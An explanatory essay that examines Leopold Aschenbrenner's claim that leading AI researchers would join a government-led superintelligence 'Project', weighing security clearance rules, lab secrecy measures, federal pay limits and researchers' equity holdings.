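# Would top AI researchers join "The Project"? Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim and the replies to it

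## What did Aschenbrenner say about who would join The Project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor and a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays in which he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans. He calls this effort The Project and expects a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site to work on it. The usual objections are that security clearance, secrecy and lower pay would keep them away. Readers have also attributed things to him that he didn't claim.

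Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. He worked at the Future Fund, a foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried financed, and then joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He gave a longer account in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), which came out on the same day as his essays. He said the company also objected that he had told outsiders, one of them at a think tank, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a government project, an idea he had not yet published. AGI is AI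 that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research itself.

Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind the largest models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and that better algorithms add about the same again, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He also expects developers to turn chatbots into agents that work like remote employees. Extrapolating these trends, he predicts AGI by about 2027. He expects AI research to be one of the first jobs AGI takes over, with the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers making perhaps a decade of progress in a year. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. He thinks a country that reached it two years before its rivals could have a military lead like the American coalition's in the first Gulf War.

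He then argues for government involvement in the chapter *IV. The Project*, saying that a startup cannot keep such a system from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon, and that companies racing each other will skimp on safety. An earlier chapter, *IIIb. Lock Down the Labs*, lists the security he thinks the work will need, including vetting, constant monitoring and a SCIF, a sealed and guarded workspace for highly classified material. These two chapters contain most of what he wrote about the people involved.

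### The staffing passages

He puts the core team at "a few hundred researchers" and predicts that they will move to a secure location by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, while the country builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He does not explain where the number comes from. In *Lock Down the Labs* he guesses that only dozens of people at a given lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and dozens at each of several labs would add up to a few hundred. He told Patel, in a different context, that someone who could pick the best AI researchers in the world might need only about 300. Both remarks suggest a small and very selective group, though neither is an estimate of The Project's staff.

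Aschenbrenner says the rest in the last lines of the chapter, just below a picture of Robert Oppenheimer and Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. He addresses "those of us who get the call" and signs off with "See you in the desert, friends." It will be stressful, he writes, but they will have a duty to serve the free world and all of humanity, and if they come through it they will look back on it as the most important thing they ever did. The facility probably won't have the comforts of the "ridiculously-overcomped-AI-researcher-lifestyle", but he thinks it won't be so bad. San Francisco already feels to him like a college town for AI researchers, and he expects the same small circle at the site, worrying over trend lines by day and gossiping about lab politics at the weekend.

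The passage is more a farewell to colleagues than a forecast, and it is easy to expect too much of it. Nobody in it refuses to join. People "get the call", so somebody else chooses them, and Aschenbrenner seems to include himself among those chosen. He offers the comfort that researchers would keep their social world because all of it would move with them. That is a decent point about how people choose jobs, but it only works if most of the others go too, and he does not consider what would happen if the first twenty people on the list said no.

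The joke about overpaid researchers is the closest he comes to discussing salaries in the chapter. He concedes that life at the site would be less comfortable, but he never says that researchers would work at civil service pay, and he names no figure.

### The exchange with Patel

About two hours into the interview, Patel asked Aschenbrenner about practical difficulties, including whether AI researchers would actually join The Project and how the government would merge three or more teams that were each training their own models. Aschenbrenner answered the merger question first. He said Google had combined its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, and it was "a little messy, but it was fine".

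Aschenbrenner conceded that top AI researchers "wouldn't sign up for it today" and said it would seem crazy to people. But he did not think anyone had ever told these researchers that their work was the most important thing for the security of the United States and the future of democracy. He cited the Manhattan Project, which he said was contentious until the military need became clear, and concluded that "a lot of people will come around".

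That is the fullest statement of the claim, and it is part of a ninety-second answer in an interview of more than four hours. He imagines somebody giving a speech that ends with a plea not to talk about the secrets. Asking people to stop gossiping at parties is a much smaller request than asking them to move to a guarded site, but he goes from one to the other without mentioning the difference.

A few minutes later he added that recruiters might present the race with China as background rather than as their whole case. They would also tell researchers that a government project could keep the technology from North Korea and leave more room to make it safe than a commercial race between the heads of the labs would. This matters for the many people in the field who worry about safety and don't want an arms race.

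Put in order, with the steps he leaves out filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. AI that can do the work of AI researchers arrives around 2027, and superintelligence soon after. Aschenbrenner defends this at length, with the trends described above.
2. The danger becomes plain to leading scientists, executives and officials. He supports this by analogy. In early 2020 almost nobody took Covid seriously, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects some frightening demonstration to do the same for AI, perhaps a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, and he admits that a lot depends on when such warnings come.
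3. The government then takes control in some form. This is the subject of chapter IV and he argues it from several directions.
4. Keeping the work from foreign spies means moving the core team to a secure site under close watch. He argues this in *Lock Down the Labs*.
5. Researchers would refuse today mainly because they cannot yet see the emergency and nobody has explained to them what their work means for the country. He asserts this.
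6. Once they see it and hear the case, enough of the right people will accept the conditions. He asserts this too, with the Manhattan Project as his one example.
7. So The Project gets its few hundred researchers.

Aschenbrenner spends pages arguing for the steps about machines and governments, but only a few sentences on the steps about what people would do. The nearest thing to evidence for the latter is a remark in chapter IV that his San Francisco friends are surprised by the idea of The Project but mostly find it obvious once they have considered it. That remark is about whether the government would step in, and he does not report asking any of them whether they would join.

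The Manhattan Project supports Aschenbrenner's claim that top researchers would join less than it first seems to. In the chapter, he uses it mainly to show how scientists came to believe the bomb was possible. Many doubted it, but a majority changed their minds when the experimental results came in. That is a precedent for experts coming to agree, but it doesn't explain why the physicists then enlisted or how they felt about it afterwards.

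Even if "a lot of people" come around, some of the researchers who would be hardest to replace might not be among them. If a few hundred researchers are enough because they are the best few hundred, each refusal matters more than it would in a large organisation.

### Prediction and duty

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry and wishes things were otherwise, but that The Project is coming anyway. He repeated the distinction to Patel. His claim that the government will take over is descriptive, but the chapter as a whole is less clearly so, because he also calls The Project the only sane option.

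Aschenbrenner mixes prediction with moral judgement when he discusses recruitment. He predicts that "a lot of people will come around" and also holds that those who get the call will have a duty to serve. A reader could accept the duty but doubt that anyone will act on it, or expect researchers to sign up in large numbers but think they would be making a mistake. Patel came close to the second view when he said that many who worked on the bomb had regretted it.

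The prediction is also conditional on an emergency. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he did not expect the government to nationalise anything "tomorrow" and that it would not act while the situation was still unclear. He thought it would move too late, as it had with Covid. So a survey in which researchers said today that they would never work in a SCIF would not refute him, and he said much the same himself. This is perhaps a weakness in the claim, because until the emergency arrives, hardly anything researchers say about their intentions can count against it. The best available tests are indirect, such as looking at what comparable people did in comparable situations.

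### What form The Project would take

How much a recruit would give up depends on who the employer is, and Aschenbrenner leaves that open. In the interview he describes possibilities ranging from nationalisation, or a government project that absorbs everyone, to a public-private partnership or something like defence contracting. In chapter IV he writes that it need not look like literal nationalisation, with lab researchers working for the military, but adds "though it might!" He expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs agree more or less voluntarily to merge, followed by a joint venture of labs, cloud computing companies and government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Speaking to Patel, he also compared the project to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines by promising companies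 large orders in advance.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner treats literal nationalisation as one possibility but expects something else. Some readers have still taken him to be advocating it. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes him as calling for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That reading has some basis, because Aschenbrenner uses the word "nationalize" loosely in conversation, at one point saying that ideally it would happen "early enough to lock stuff down".

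The difference could affect researchers' pay and shares. Under outright nationalisation, they would presumably become public employees on public salaries, and the government would have to decide what to do about their shares in the lab. If they instead stayed with private companies that worked for the government as contractors, those companies could keep paying their existing salaries, and their shares might even gain value. Aschenbrenner does not spell this out, but it follows from the arrangements he describes. The objection that researchers would never accept government wages therefore applies to a form of The Project that he thinks less likely.

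Other drawbacks for researchers would be much the same whether The Project was run by the government or as a joint venture. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge, so a researcher who chose Anthropic over OpenAI on principle would lose that choice either way. The restrictions in *Lock Down the Labs* are a response to the threat of espionage, which doesn't depend on who the employer is. When Patel pressed for a looser arrangement, with several private companies and some official oversight, Aschenbrenner answered that at the very least the intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security. Patel said he would worry if The Project were directly part of the military. Aschenbrenner asked in return whether Skunk Works, where engineers at the private company Lockheed Martin develop aircraft in secret, was part of the military.

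### His timetable, then and now

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, The Project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, rapid self-improvement by AI to begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. But in a letter of 24 November 2026, he told investors in his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026). The press coverage of the letter is mostly about markets and the fund's 65% loss in the third quarter, so it is a poor guide to whether he still expects The Project. The 2024 interview remains his fullest statement on who would join.

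Several of Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have held up well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with foreseeing the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, the troubles of traditional software firms and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. These four do not include a government project. The closest thing to one in name is President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Trump named its four leaders in October 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

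The new dates also matter for recruitment. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner now thinks automated systems may have largely replaced human AI researchers by the end of 2027. His letter includes a projection that about 95% of Anthropic's work on developing models could be fully automated by November 2027. He acknowledges that some research still needs human judgement and that scarce computing power limits the number of experiments. Still, if he is right about the timing of both The Project and automation, the few hundred researchers would be moving to the desert at about the time that machines took over most of their work.

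He partly anticipated this in 2024. He told Patel that lab employees had enormous power for the moment but would lose it as AI automated their jobs. In a footnote to chapter IV, he wrote that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without any help from the staff, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. This implies that The Project needs willing researchers only between the time the emergency becomes obvious and the time AI can replace them. He also expects the government to act late, which would leave it fewer people to persuade.

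## Would clearance and secrecy keep researchers out?

Anyone who joined The Project would work under rules that hardly any AI researcher lives with today. Aschenbrenner lists them in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. All research staff would work in a SCIF. They would need security clearances after "extreme personnel vetting", take regular integrity tests and accept constant monitoring. Under "rigid information siloing", each person would have access only to the parts of the work they needed to know. Nobody could run code without someone else's approval. He also wants "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but doesn't say whether he means leaving the building, the country or the job. Earlier in the chapter, he argues that only the government can do this properly, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. He calls the list a taste of what security would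 require and says he is no expert on clearances.

Clearance and secrecy are meant to prevent espionage. Guards and locked-down computers can do a lot to protect model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to guard because researchers carry them in their heads. People at trading firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thinks many AI secrets could leak in a similarly short talk. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published by their company Gladstone AI, that some lab researchers think ten minutes would be enough. Aschenbrenner says that in 2024 thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, and that a Chinese lab could have offered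 any of them $100 million to switch sides.

The trading firms are a slightly awkward example for Aschenbrenner because they keep their secrets without SCIFs or clearances. He accepts that labs could protect themselves from ordinary commercial spying in the same way. His case for the harsher rules depends on China making it a top priority to steal AGI and committing billions of dollars and thousands of people to the effort.

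Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows research. He argues that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab competing with others, but the country is better off progressing at 90% speed and keeping its lead than going at full speed and having everything stolen. He adds that labs would suffer less if they tightened security gradually than if they waited for a sudden crackdown. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and it covers the slowdown for researchers who stay. If the rules also drove away some of the people with the best ideas, the loss could be much larger.

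Aschenbrenner wants *all* research staff to work in a SCIF, even though he guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Sella Nevo, who led the study of weight security that Aschenbrenner recommends, prefers to restrict fewer people. The study, for the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo explains that even this level wouldn't put a whole organisation in a SCIF, because most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. However, a separate RAND study describes algorithmic insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, and "far harder to contain". If Aschenbrenner is right that these secrets matter most, the strict rules may have to cover more people than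 Nevo suggests.

Commentators tend not to distinguish between researchers whom the government would not clear and those who would refuse the conditions. A stirring speech might win over those who object to the conditions, but it would not get anyone cleared.

### Researchers the government would not clear

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, limits regular security clearances to US citizens. An agency that badly needs a foreigner's expertise can grant limited access for a particular project. That access can't go beyond what the United States would release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. Under these rules, a British researcher might see a fair amount, while a Chinese researcher might see almost nothing. Harris and Harris want the government to expand this kind of access aggressively.

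Citizens still have to pass vetting to get a clearance. Investigators check criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph test. Officials then apply the SEAD-4 guidelines. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors they weigh. They also consider drug use. Past use need not disqualify an applicant, but federal law bars people who currently use illegal drugs from getting a clearance.

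The standard clearance check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that the top-secret process is too slow and misses a lot. For instance, it makes little use of public online information, and it may miss a criminal record in one county if the person moves across the country. If The Project began in the rush that Aschenbrenner expects, a year's wait could use up much of the time between AGI and superintelligence. But officials can hurry a clearance when they want to, as in 1943, when Groves ordered Oppenheimer's over the objections of army security officers.

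It is hard to say how many leading researchers the citizenship rule would exclude, because the labs don't publish figures by nationality. The best-known statistics measure something else:

- In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The data go up to September 2022, and CSET notes that about 74% of the sample held university posts and that most were late in their careers or retired.
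- Among top researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States, as VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports from work by the think tank MacroPolo. The Chinese share had been 27% in 2019. Brookings points out that this method misses people who grew up in China and went to an American university.
- A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high portion of employees were Chinese nationals.

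AI Frontiers says nearly 50% of top AI researchers are originally from China, but that figure covers researchers worldwide, so it overstates the problem for American labs. Birthplace is also a poor guide to citizenship. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah and its researchers Andrej Karpathy and Amanda Askell were all born abroad, but LBC reported that Reuters could not determine whether they were US citizens. Visa records are only slightly more useful. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, counts 219 people approved for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, but some may have left or become permanent residents, and the count excludes foreigners on other visas.

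Oschinski et al. (2025) report that more than half of the people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States from 2015 to 2017 were foreign nationals. This is the closest figure to the share of AI researchers who are not citizens. It covers much more than AI, and some of those graduates will have since become citizens or gone home, but it is good enough for a rough calculation.

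This example starts with 300 researchers and rounds the non-citizen share to half. There are no good figures for how many would refuse, so it assumes 20% in one case and 50% in the other, with citizens and non-citizens equally likely to refuse.

| | 20% refuse | 50% refuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| The government accepts only citizens | 120 remain | 75 remain |
| The government accepts everyone | 240 remain | 150 remain |

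With these numbers, the citizenship rule alone excludes as many people as a 50% refusal rate would. To recruit 300 citizens, The Project would have to approach 750 researchers in the first case and 1,200 in the second. It could probably find that many, since thousands of people knew the labs' secrets in 2024. Whether they would be good enough depends on how much less able the 1,200th researcher on the list is than the 300th.

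The table is too generous in assuming that every citizen would pass. Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people through relatives and property in China, and Harris and Harris report that it does this to some American citizens too. According to their sources, the pressure may start with limits on a relative's healthcare or career and can go as far as imprisonment. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai might therefore fail the foreign-influence test without having done anything wrong. The Harrises accept a direct trade-off between security and technical talent. They also ask what a national project should do with the researchers who don't pass, but they black out part of their answer.

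Researchers who are shut out could end up working for a rival. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) traced 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at one six years later, despite visa trouble and a widespread feeling of being under suspicion. Only ten had gone to work in China, but two founded start-ups there and two more took senior posts at large AI-focused technology companies. A rule that shut out half the field would presumably send more researchers to China.

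In chapter IV, Aschenbrenner hopes to bring close allies into the project, and he names the UK in particular because Google DeepMind is there. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nearly a week later, many of its staff still had little idea why, according to NDTV. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

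British citizens got no special treatment under that order. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers as well, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That sounds more like a delay than a permanent exclusion, but it is far from a joint project.

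Just Security recommends a gentler option, which is to scale the checks to what each person can access. Most employees would need only basic screening, while the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting, so at least part of the government seems open to this. Kannegieter (2024) warns in *AI Timelines and National Security* that restricting non-American researchers could stifle the innovation and collaboration that the hard problems need. The citizenship rule is a serious obstacle to The Project, perhaps the most serious in this section, but a president who thought the emergency was real could relax it with another executive order.

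### Researchers who would refuse the conditions

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and later a White House adviser on AI, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a start-up instead. According to the article, a modern Manhattan Project would face more competition for talent than the original did, since it would be bidding against rich technology companies.

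This is a good objection to a government project that runs alongside the private labs. It is weaker against the version Aschenbrenner expects, in which the leading labs merge into The Project. Researchers could still leave for a start-up, but they would lose access to the largest computers and probably the most interesting work. Ball is also guessing what engineers would do, and the article doesn't quote any.

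Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, executives and intelligence professionals, and came to a more hopeful view, though the conditions they describe are strict. Researchers would answer detailed questions about family and travel, be actively surveilled, and hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. Harris and Harris expect these measures to slow research and frustrate researchers, and they describe a deep aversion at most labs to anything beyond token security. They also recommend building far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, and concede that this may put off people who are used to San Francisco. But they write that many frontier researchers see their work as "a calling rather than a job", and they suspect that many of the best would put up with a remote and heavily guarded site "rather than be left behind".

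That supports Aschenbrenner, and it comes from people who know the labs well. But the Harrises say only that they "suspect" it, and they don't report how many researchers they asked or what those researchers answered. The fear of being left behind also does little to bring in the first few researchers, a weakness it shares with Aschenbrenner's point about moving with one's friends.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses an example from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to suggest that scientists can change their minds about secrecy. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission in case Germany used it. Most of them rebuffed him, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite could work in a reactor. When Szilard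 asked him to keep the result quiet, Fermi "really lost his temper" and called the idea absurd, but he gave way after further appeals. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly, and the Germans had no published result to check his against. They turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb programme, although historians have also given other reasons for its failure.

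The story shows a very good scientist giving up a principle under pressure from a colleague, but Fermi only agreed to leave a paper unpublished. He went on working at Columbia University and living at home, and nobody read his letters. The leading AI labs have already stopped publishing their main advances, as Aschenbrenner points out, so their researchers have made roughly the concession that Szilard wanted from Fermi. Joining The Project would require much more of them. Also, neither Szilard nor Fermi was an American citizen in 1940, so today's clearance rule would have kept both out.

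Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that Oppenheimer directed in New Mexico, is a closer parallel. Families arrived by train under code names, lived in government housing and sent their children to school behind fences. Censors read their mail. According to AI Frontiers, staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, not with their families, and they had to report contacts outside their usual circle.

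Groves wanted strict compartmentation, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff discuss the whole project at a regular colloquium, arguing that they would solve problems faster that way. Edward Condon, a distinguished physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks in 1943 and gave the security policy as a main reason. Most of the other scientists stayed. The precedent is therefore fairly encouraging for Aschenbrenner, partly because scientists whom Groves couldn't easily replace got the rules loosened. But the looser rules also weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed what he learned there to the Soviet Union.

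A modern site would also watch people more closely than Groves could. Anne Neuberger became chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. She told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be threats. It began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and it monitored staff for unusual behaviour.

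Some of these restrictions already exist at AI labs. OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, with stricter control of sensitive information and more vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under what the company calls "information tenting", for example, people developing its o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who had been given access, as The Decoder reported. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, also describes fingerprint checks and computers that block outside connections unless someone approves them, and suggests that OpenAI may have been worried about Meta poaching its staff as well as about China.

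The labs have since gone further. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and now walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

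Researchers at these companies already live with restricted access to information, vetting and some monitoring, which would have seemed strange to many of them in 2024. This is roughly the gradual tightening that Aschenbrenner recommended, and it makes joining The Project a smaller change. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, still puts the labs at about the third of RAND's five security levels, enough to disrupt criminal gangs but not hostile states. Much of the security they have yet to add would affect researchers outside working hours. An OpenAI employee can still go home to San Francisco, keep a private phone, and resign to join a competitor.

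## Would researchers accept lower pay?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner mentions pay only in a joke about the "ridiculously-overcomped" researcher's lifestyle, where he assures readers that "it won't be so bad" at the secure site. Lab pay has since risen so much that a researcher willing to accept the guards and the polygraph might still hesitate over the money.

The cut would be largest if the government employed researchers directly, because federal pay limits don't cover a contractor's staff.

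### What the government can pay

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $197,200 a year and those of senior scientists at $228,000, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Bonuses can raise the total to $253,100, or to $292,300 for some senior staff.

Agencies can pay more to a few exceptionally qualified people through critical position pay. Since August 2026, the director of OPM has been able to approve salaries above $253,100 without asking the president (Kupor 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). The new rules set no fixed maximum, but an agency has to justify the salary with evidence such as private-sector pay for similar jobs.

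The law allows 800 of these posts across the whole government. President Trump has approved up to 400 of them for investment programmes related to national security, with salaries of up to $400,000. Of the rest, OPM had authorised 65 in 2025, but agencies reported only 25 people in them, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). If the government filled all 400 investment posts and kept the other 65, it would have 335 left, about the size of Aschenbrenner's core team.

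Title 10 of the U.S. Code has a separate exception for military laboratories. They can pay up to 150% of the top executive salary, or about $380,000 this year, and more if the head of the military department approves. But each department can have only five such posts, so the exception would cover at most 15 people across the Army, Navy and Air Force.

The government could therefore pay a few hundred researchers unusually well without a new law, but matching the labs' pay would be much harder politically. Paying 300 people $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, or 0.3% of the price of the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner expects the country to build. But each researcher would earn 25 times the president's salary. Congress would probably reject that today, though it might not in the kind of emergency Aschenbrenner has in mind.

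### If private companies employed them

In a footnote to the chapter on The Project, Aschenbrenner calls the version he expects "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He points out that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. As he thought about the details, The Project increasingly sounded to him like a private effort that hands its results to the government. He thought officials could help with security and perhaps capital, and wondered what else they would contribute.

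If Mowshowitz is right, most of the objection about pay no longer applies, but some problems remain. On many contracts, federal law caps the government's reimbursement for any one employee's pay at somewhere above $600,000 a year. A company can pay the rest itself, but that gets harder if The Project makes up most of its business. Merging the labs would also require deciding how much a share in Anthropic was worth relative to a share in OpenAI. Aschenbrenner sets such details aside, but they would matter a great deal to researchers with most of their wealth in one lab's shares.

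### What researchers would give up

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company's staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter, or about $1.28 million a year. At the $253,100 ceiling, the average employee would lose about $1.03 million a year, or 80%. Even one of the $400,000 posts would mean a 69% cut.

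These figures cover all of the company's staff, not just researchers, and include benefits and payroll taxes as well as pay. Leading researchers presumably earn more than the average. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion Anthropic spent on staff that quarter was stock. The rest works out at about $450,000 a year per person.

The shares employees have already accumulated are worth far more than a year's pay. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's staff held about $44 million each on average, and at least 400 early employees had $100 million or more, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows that the average is a gross figure, based on multiplying all outstanding options and stock units by the share price. Employees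 with options have to pay to exercise them, and everyone owes tax. The early employees also raise the average, so a typical recent hire has much less.

Even so, the salary cut looks small compared with these holdings. If The Project ran for three years and paid $253,100 a year, the average Anthropic employee would lose about $3.1 million in pay, equal to 7% of a $44 million holding. Someone who could keep all their shares might reasonably agree with Aschenbrenner that it wouldn't be so bad.

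Researchers who left to join The Project might not be able to keep all their stock units. According to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), employees usually forfeit unvested stock units when they leave a company. Anthropic's outstanding stock units, excluding options, come to about $16 million per employee. If half of those were unvested, someone who resigned to join The Project would immediately lose $8 million, nearly eight times the first year's pay cut.

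The possible loss of deferred pay was an "existential challenge" for Tech Force, according to OPM. The government set up the programme to bring about 1,000 engineers and AI specialists into federal agencies, and Fortune (2025) gave the salary range as $150,000 to $200,000. In March 2026 the Justice Department offered a solution in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), under which recruits can take one or two years of unpaid leave from their company while the stock units they already have keep vesting. Grace Dille, of the trade publication MeriTalk, lists OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's public-sector arm among the partner companies.

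This solution doesn't fit The Project very well. The Justice Department had in mind fairly junior staff from a large, diversified public company, who would stay out of any government business affecting their employer. Almost all of the researchers' work on The Project would affect their employers. The department also warned that a company could have difficulties if it earned much of its revenue from the agency its employee was joining, and the department did not consider start-ups.

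Vested shares raise a different problem, because federal employees cannot work on matters in which they have a financial interest. If the government hired a researcher directly, they might have to sell their shares or get a waiver. According to Fore, Anthropic lets staff other than the founders sell 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. A researcher asked to join The Project in early 2027 could still hold more than half of their stock.

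But wealth can make a pay cut easier to accept. A researcher who has just sold $20 million of shares doesn't need the lab's salary. Anthropic's staff will be able to sell more of their stock during roughly the period when Aschenbrenner expects The Project to start recruiting, though they will also be able to afford not to work at all.

### Do researchers turn down money?

Some evidence comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages to help the company catch up in AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and none of his best people had accepted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said plenty of his employees had turned Meta down, and some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. Both men were trying to keep their staff at the time, and several well-known OpenAI researchers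 did go to Meta.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with top bonuses and an exceptional share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A federal scientist paid at the $253,100 ceiling would need more than 5,900 years to earn that much.

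Tulloch refused, but he joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has disclosed. In September 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. Kabir describes a researcher whom Meta recruited for more than $1 billion and who left after a year. If this is Tulloch, Kabir seems to have confused the offer Tulloch refused with the terms he later accepted.

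These refusals don't show that researchers would accept lower pay. Tulloch had a founder's stake in his own company. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it went public at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. New share issues will have diluted the gain for employees, but many of those who turned down Meta may have ended up richer for it. The refusals do show that a very large offer can fail to persuade a researcher who likes their current job. That is encouraging for Aschenbrenner but also awkward, because The Project would be asking people to leave their jobs too.

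Researchers who went to work for governments are better evidence. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. The institute has advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, so even the highest salary is well below what a leading lab pays. In the United States, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. He had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models, but he joined from a non-profit he had founded, so he wasn't giving up a lab salary.

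These cases show that some senior researchers will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere if they think the work matters. But the cases are few, and these researchers chose jobs testing AI or making it safer rather than building it. They could also publish much of their research and resign when they liked, which The Project's staff probably could not do.

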